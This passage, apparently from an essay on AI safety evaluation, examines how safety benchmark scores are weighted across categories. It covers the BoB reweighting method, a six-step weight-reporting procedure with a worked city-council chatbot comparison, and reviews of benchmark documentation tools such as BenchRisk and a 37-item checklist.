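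| Models with scores on the copies | Average places moved, equal weights | Average places moved, BoB |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.95 | 0.63 |
| 75% | 1.61 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.76 |

With complete copies, BoB reduced the average movement by about two-thirds, although one model still moved 44 places. With few scores on the copies, BoB did slightly worse than equal weighting because each benchmark has a single weight for all models. A model with scores on all five listings gets the full unit of weight for that ability, but a model with a score only on the original gets a fifth of a unit. A developer whose model resists jailbreaks badly could therefore make the poor result count for less by reporting only one of five similar jailbreak benchmarks.

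To fix this, Lin and Lin calculate the densities separately for each model, using only the benchmarks that it reports. Average movement in the last row then falls to 0.15 places, and this version beat equal weighting in all 88 scenarios. They developed it after finding the problem and tested it mostly on artificial copies, so its performance on real overlapping benchmarks is less certain. It also can't help when a developer reports none of the five.

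The weights did not improve how well the ranking predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fit. The rank correlation with those results was about 0.002 higher or lower than under equal weighting, well within sampling error. Using all eligible benchmarks instead of ten selected ones raised the correlation from 0.80 to 0.84 for models with at least three scores on the selected ten. BoB therefore mainly protects against duplicates.

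In a safety suite, this method would stop ten benchmarks on rude language from getting ten times the weight of a single benchmark on biological weapons. But it would give the two topics about the same weight, because descriptions don't show how often a failure occurs or how much harm it does. A buyer or regulator would still have to supply those weights. The method's single ability scale would also hide cases where one model is safer on fraud and another on self-harm.

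### A procedure for reporting weights

An evaluator can make the choice of weights open to checking in six steps:

1. State the target population, including the share of each type of request and where the shares come from.
2. Publish the result and number of prompts for every category, and results for individual items where this is safe.
3. Publish the weights and their source, such as traffic records, expert ratings or a law.
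4. Recompute the scores under a few alternative weightings, named before testing.
5. Report the break-even weight or severity ratio for close pairs, with confidence intervals for the differences between models.
6. Claim that one model is safer overall only if it leads under every named weighting and each interval excludes zero.

Suppose a city council is choosing among three chatbots to answer residents' questions. It estimates from enquiries to its telephone line how harmful requests will divide among three categories. The council tests each chatbot on 400 independent prompts per category and publishes the failure rates.

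| | Fraud | Privacy | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of harmful requests | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model L | 4% | 10% | 12% |
| Model M | 9% | 11% | 5% |
| Model N | 14% | 18% | 16% |

The council names the expected shares as its main weights, along with two alternative sets. The last column gives the 95 percent interval for M's score minus L's, assuming the two models' results are independent.

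| Weighting | L | M | N | M minus L, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected requests | 6.6% | 9.2% | 15.4% | +0.2 to +5.0 |
| Equal categories | 8.7% | 8.3% | 16.0% | −2.6 to +1.9 |
| Expected requests, with self-harm failures five times as bad | 8.1% | 8.0% | 15.6% | −2.3 to +2.1 |

The council can say that N is the least safe of the three. It trails both other models by at least 6 points under every weighting, and the intervals for those differences all exclude zero. N also has the highest failure rate in each category, so no other weights would change its rank in these results.

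Neither L nor M is better overall. L should produce fewer unsafe responses to the expected requests. M does less expected harm if a self-harm failure is more than 4.7 times as bad as a failure in the other categories. That break-even ratio is an estimate, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.2 to 12. A council that considers a self-harm failure 5 times as bad therefore can't choose between L and M on this evidence, while one that considers it 20 times as bad can choose M.

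### What existing reporting tools ask

Several groups have designed forms and checklists for documenting benchmarks. Most ask for information that an evaluator needs to choose weights, but few ask for the weights.

Bordes and colleagues' fact sheet has 27 questions about who made an evaluation, what it measures, how its data are organised, how it works and how reliable it is. An evaluator could state the weights under "aggregation across examples", which the framework lists as one step of the evaluation protocol, but Bordes and colleagues leave them out of their own completed examples. The sheet for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, lists 80 questions in eight categories and describes how a judge compares the answers, but does not give each category's weight.

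Reuel and colleagues use a hierarchy that links each published score to a family of benchmarks, a composite, a benchmark, a subset and a metric. A reader can trace a composite score to the results behind it, which is necessary for recomputing it, but the hierarchy does not record each result's share of the total.

BenchRisk scores the benchmarks themselves. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways they could mislead users, and 196 possible safeguards, in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. A benchmark earns points for each safeguard in five areas: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity. The paper discusses problems such as tasks defined too broadly, unreliable judges and scores reported without uncertainty, but not unstated weights.

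BenchRisk also needs weights. McGregor and colleagues estimated how serious each problem is and how much each safeguard helps, and the overall score is the plain average of the five areas. WinoGrande, a reasoning test, averages 51 but scores 4 in its weakest area, while BIG-Bench Hard averages 43 and scores 24 in its weakest. Which test ranks higher depends on whether a reader uses the average or the minimum, and BenchRisk reports both.

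AILuminate ranks first on both measures, and it shares authors with BenchRisk. BenchRisk began as a list of problems found while making AILuminate's predecessor, and AILuminate's makers set out to fix them. McGregor and colleagues mark the benchmarks that share authors with BenchRisk and acknowledge that their method may favour those they examined early. A group with no connection to AILuminate would be better placed to set the severity estimates, though AILuminate may well deserve its rank.

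In their 37-item checklist, Yu and colleagues come closest to asking about weights when they ask benchmark makers to adjust failure rates for real-world prevalence, which they rate as high effort. They also ask where any severity scale comes from, whether its levels represent equal steps, and whose values define harm, and they request confidence intervals for the main results. An evaluator who answers all of these has most of the information needed to set frequency or severity weights, but Yu and colleagues don't ask for the final weights or for results under alternative weights.

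The omission matters in Yu and colleagues' own worked example, AIR-Bench 2024. They find that it fully satisfies 7 of the 37 checklist items, partly satisfies 15 and does not satisfy the other 15. They note that it lacks confidence intervals, but not that its average can change depending on which level of its taxonomy has equal weights. Adding a checklist item for reporting the weights, their source and the effect of changing them would cover this.

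### Objections to publishing more

Developers who know the weights can concentrate on the heaviest categories. If weapons requests carry 3 percent of the weight, improving a model's responses to them raises its score very little. Keeping the weights secret offers limited protection, because the number of prompts per category often reveals them. It also prevents buyers from checking whether a score applies to them. When the weights reflect expected harm, some of the developer's effort goes where it does the most good. A separate limit for weapons deals with the neglected category directly. Benchmark makers should still replace prompts regularly, since a developer can train on familiar prompts without making its model safer in general.

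Publishing results for individual items carries a greater risk of exposing the test. McGregor and colleagues found that most benchmarks score poorly on longevity, largely because academic researchers publish their data so that others can repeat the work. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private test prompts per language. MLCommons can therefore publish AILuminate's hazard grades without releasing the official test.

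To change category weights, readers need only the number of prompts and failures in each category, not the text of the prompts. To calculate an accurate interval for the difference between two models, they also need the models' joint results. An evaluator can publish a table of coded items with their categories and outcomes, or give it only to auditors. Developers could still overfit to the benchmark without seeing the prompts, because repeated scores also reveal information. The private version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, was used for about 10,000 evaluations in four years of competitions, and its makers suspect that competitors overfitted to it.

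The third objection is that more scores give people more to choose from. In the council's report, L's developer could accurately quote the expected-request scores, and M's developer the equal-category scores. Choosing the main weighting and the alternatives before testing limits this freedom, and publishing all the scores together lets a buyer see what each developer left out. The sixth step also prevents an evaluator from claiming a winner merely because one of many weightings produces a clear lead. Each added alternative makes it harder to establish a winner, so an evaluator should include only weightings that correspond to a real user or a serious disagreement about harm.
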